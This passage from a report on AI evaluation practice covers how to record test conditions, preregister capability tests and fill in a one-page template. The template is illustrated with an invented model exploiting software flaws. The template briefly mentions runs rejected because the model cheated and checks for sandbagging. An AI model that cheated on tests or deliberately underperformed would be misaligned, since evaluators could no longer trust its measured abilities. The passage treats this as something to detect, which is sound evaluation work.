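Developers write system cards under time pressure, and a long form adds to their work. Reuel and colleagues note that such forms haven't been widely adopted, so their system extracts the information automatically. It can't recover a setting that nobody recorded, though. The easiest solution is for the testing software to save the settings with every run, so that developers only have to publish them.

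Most of the remaining fields take little writing. McCaslin and colleagues filled in examples for their own standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. The main expense is extra runs. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, testing one model on 400 flaws in a common harness would cost $4,000. Testing a random sample of 100 flaws would cost $1,000, but the standard error for a model that solves 27% would double from 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points. That is usually precise enough for a comparison condition. A developer that can't afford this can still report that it tested only one condition and explain why.

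The international network does not specify which practices a small testing group should prioritize. A sensible minimum would be to report the model version, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the budget. These take almost no effort to record, and an error in any of them can change what a result means.

### Registering the conditions in advance

A developer can describe a published test in full and still mislead readers if it ran several tests and chose the most flattering. Suppose a chatbot refuses 88% of harmful requests under each of five system prompts, and its developer wants to claim 90%. The developer tests each prompt on a different set of 300 requests. Any one test has about a 16.5% chance of reaching 90% by luck, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.835^5 ≈ 59%. If the developer publishes only that test, readers can't tell that it was picked from five,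 even if the report lists all of its conditions.

Preregistration makes this harder to hide. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a preregistration procedure for AI testing, based partly on clinical trials, where most countries require researchers to register their methods and analysis plans. They argue that AI developers, much like drug companies, have an incentive to publish good results and withhold bad ones. They also warn that a preregistration form completed after the test can make questionable practices look respectable.

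Testers can depart from their registered plan if they record the change and give a reason. For example, readers of *Safety Under Scaffolding* could compare the early version's keyword scoring with the registered plan, which specified a model as judge.

Preregistration is harder for best-effort tests, because the testers are searching for a prompt or harness that they can't describe in advance. They can still register which tasks they will hold back for the final score, how long they will spend searching, when they will stop, and which result would change the decision. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a developer that preregisters that a score below 60%, the level of a novice, would be strong evidence against expert ability in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would only mean that more tests were needed.

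According to the network, it is best practice to review and approve the planned experiments before the testers start setting up the model. An outside group can do this fairly easily, but a developer has access to its model throughout training and could run a test privately before registering it. A developer's registration is therefore more convincing if an outside party also chooses or holds the final tasks.

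Preregistration adds little to a claim that a model can do something, since one genuine success proves the claim whether or not anyone planned the test. It matters much more for claims that a model can't do something or rarely does it, because leaving out a few inconvenient runs could reverse the conclusion. Public examples of preregistration are still hard to find. The survey by Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to a preregistration, and the field was empty for every benchmark.

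### A one-page template

The template below combines the proposals and adds the common condition. It is filled in for Birch's best-effort result in the invented example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and standard | With a setup built for it, Birch can exploit more than half of flaws like these; best effort |
| Model | Birch 2.1, version of October 3, 2026, helpful-only; not the released version |
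| Safeguards | None |
| Prompts | No product system prompt; tuned instructions; two demonstrations taken from the tuning tasks |
| Sampling | High reasoning effort; the model has no temperature setting |
| Harness and tools | Custom harness with a command line, debugger and compaction; no internet |
| Budget | One attempt per flaw; up to 10 million tokens and six hours; average cost $12 |
| Elicitation effort | Three engineers for six weeks, using 600 other flaws |
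| Tasks and scoring | 400 unpublished flaws; success means retrieving a secret file |
| Result | 232 of 400, or 58% (95% interval 53% to 63%); about $21 per success |
| Common condition | 27% in the shared plain harness, with the same version, tasks and budget |
| Other conditions | 43% with the setup from the end of week one; 49% with 5 million tokens, so the score may still have been rising at the limit |
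| Validity checks | People read every successful run and rejected nine for cheating; three refusals counted as failures; no sign of sandbagging in 100 failed runs |
| Registration | Tasks, scoring, budget and stopping rule registered with an outside institute on September 1; one change, from a four-hour to a six-hour limit after a pilot |
| Withheld details | Text of the tuned instructions; the institute read it and confirms that it contains no solutions to the test tasks |
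| Next test | By April 2027, or sooner if a better public harness appears |

The entries let a reader redo some of the reasoning. For example, counting the three refusals as successes would raise the result only from 58% to 58.75%, so the refusals can't have lowered the measured ability by much.

For a typical-user claim, the developer should replace the rows on the harness and elicitation effort with rows for the source of the conversations, the people and products left out, any weighting, and the grader's error rate. For an adversarial claim, it should add rows for the seven terms used earlier to describe an attacker.

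Now suppose Birch's developer had published this sentence instead: "Testing shows that Birch is safer than Alder, because it solved only 27% of hacking tasks, compared with 34%." Both numbers are correct, but they come from the setup that suits Birch least. The test also measured ability without safeguards, so it can't show which product is safer. With the conditions included, the claim becomes:

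"Without safeguards and with one attempt per flaw, Birch 2.1 exploited 27% of 400 unpublished software flaws using the same plain harness as Alder, which exploited 34%. After one week of tuning for each model, Birch exploited 43% and Alder 44%. After six weeks, Birch exploited 58%; nobody tuned Alder for that long. We did not test the safeguards on either public product."
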